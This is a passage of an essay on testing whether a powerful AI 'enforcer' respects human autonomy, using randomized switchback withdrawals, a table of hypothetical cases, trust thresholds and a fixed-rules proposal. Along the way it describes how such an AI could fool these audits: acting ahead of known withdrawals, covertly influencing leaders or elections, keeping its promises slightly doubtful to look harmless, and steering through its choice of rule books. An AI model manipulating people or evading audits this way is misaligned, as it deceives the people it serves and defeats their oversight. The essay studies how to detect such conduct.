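An enforcer could withdraw from a few policy areas at a time, with the areas and towns chosen by public draw. For a fixed period, it would lift its limits there, give no advice and contact nobody involved. The draw should take place shortly before each period and use a physical process that the enforcer can't influence, such as dice. If the enforcer knew in advance where it would have to withdraw, it could act there beforehand to shape the results.

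A switchback experiment turns a treatment on and off over time. It needs no untreated group, because each town serves as its own comparison. According to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), results tend to be imprecise when there are few switches, and past treatment can affect later outcomes (carryover).

Suppose the ten towns' policy is safe enough for towns to try levels 9 and 10 for a while. Each year the draw frees five towns, and the other five stay under the enforcer. The table gives the average levels observers would find over many draws.

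| Case | Supervised towns | Freed towns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: known limit of 8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| B: limit of 8, believed to be 4 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| B, if the towns distrust the withdrawal | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| C: limit of 8, influenced leadership | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| D: assignment by lot | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The test detects Case B, where freed towns that had been holding back move up to the levels they prefer. A single draw might mislead, because the result depends heavily on which towns it frees. In Case B, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.2 levels between draws, which averaging sixteen draws would reduce to about 0.3. Case D shows no difference because some freed towns move up and others move down, and these moves cancel out. Comparing each town with itself would reveal those moves.

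Case C shows no difference under either method because the influenced leaders stay in office. In statistical terms, the carryover never fades. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions, which are that a unit's outcome depends only on its present treatment, or only on its present treatment and the one a period earlier. In Case C, however, the outcome depends on what the enforcer did to a town's politics years ago.

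Longer withdrawals might help a little. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a trade-off between switching often and waiting for earlier effects to wear off. If the enforcer had changed only the leaders, and each free election had an even chance of replacing them with people who shared the residents' original views, seven in eight affected towns would have recovered after three elections. But if the residents themselves had come to prefer level 4, a withdrawal of any length might not reveal it.

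A supervised town might also copy a freed neighbour, which would make the difference between them look smaller than it should. The method can't safely test areas where the enforcer has the best reason to intervene, such as work on engineered diseases. But it can show whether the enforcer still influences decisions about schools and taxes, which it has promised to leave alone.

### Would the towns believe it?

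The third row of the table shows the test's main weakness. If towns do not believe that the enforcer will stay out, they keep holding back, and Case B looks exactly like Case C. A rise in levels is therefore strong evidence that towns had been holding back, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that they had not.

Believing the promise may require a lot of trust. Suppose a town gains *g* by choosing the level it prefers, and loses *L* if the enforcer punishes it later. It will move only if it thinks the probability that the enforcer keeps its word is greater than

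*L* / (*L* + *g*)

If the punishment would be ten times as bad as the gain is good, the town must be at least 91% sure of avoiding punishment for the gain to justify the risk. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the town must be 99% sure. Since the withdrawal ends on a fixed date, the town also has to believe that the enforcer will not punish it afterwards for choices it made during the withdrawal.

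Towns would have some reason to hesitate. In 1957 Mao Zedong encouraged Chinese intellectuals to criticise the Communist Party, and within months the party began a campaign that branded more than half a million people as "rightists". Historians disagree about whether he planned a trap or changed his mind, but the people who had spoken up suffered.

An enforcer could build trust by first letting towns defy it on unimportant matters without punishment. A town that began with no idea whether to trust it, and then saw ten withdrawals go unpunished, might reasonably put the chance that the next would also go unpunished at 11 in 12, or about 92%. But an enforcer that meant to punish defiance on important matters could also tolerate it on unimportant ones. Physical guarantees, such as cutting the enforcer's access to a town's cameras and records, would be more convincing if people could verify them.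 An enforcer that wanted to appear harmless would also do better if its promise not to punish withdrawal remained slightly doubtful, because towns that stayed out of caution would make it look as if it had never been holding them back.

### Fixed rules instead of steering

Yudkowsky proposes in *Free to Optimize* that a superintelligence should improve the background rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. He worries that a strong helper could break the link between people's choices and what happens to them, or could seem so reliable that they stop making an effort. His model is gravity. People do not pray for gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they understand how it works and know that it makes no exceptions. They learn the rule and use it for their own purposes. He compares this with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, which lets people predict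 the law and plan around it. (A reader pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already made this argument about law.)

Rules of this kind would make autonomy easier to verify in several ways. A clear and permanent limit of 8 would correct the false belief in Case B. Auditors could use the rule to work out how the enforcer would have responded to a different choice, instead of guessing. If the enforcer treated two towns differently for doing the same thing, it would have broken the rule, and anyone could say so without understanding its motives.

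Another reader objected that the rules people would want might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, which would leave people living under the control of an alien mind. In a reply below *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. This is a useful answer to Rost too, because it shifts attention from the machine's reasoning to its output. But Yudkowsky admits that modern legal systems fail his own test, because no one can know all the regulations. A ban on invasions could be fairly simple, but a ban on developing plagues would require someone to decide which research counts, and a ban on extortion between governments would require even more judgement. The enforcer would keep some discretion in those areas, and towns might again guess where the limit lies.

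A fixed rule also doesn't prove that the enforcer obeys it. If the enforcer secretly influenced an election, that would clearly violate the rule, but investigators would still have to discover it.

Choosing the rules could be a form of steering. A machine that predicted the effects of each possible rule book could propose the one that led to the future it preferred, and then never intervene again. The number of rule books it could choose from limits how finely it could steer. With 1,024 acceptable rule books, its choice could carry at most log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of influence over what happened later. The ten towns in Case A have up to 3 bits of choice each, or 30 bits in total. An enforcer that gave each town separate advice every year could soon exceed 10 bits, so a short list of simple rules that rarely change would leave it much less room to steer. If people drew the final rule book at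 random from the list, the enforcer would have no influence over the draw, but it could still have a great deal of influence over the outcome if it had written the list.
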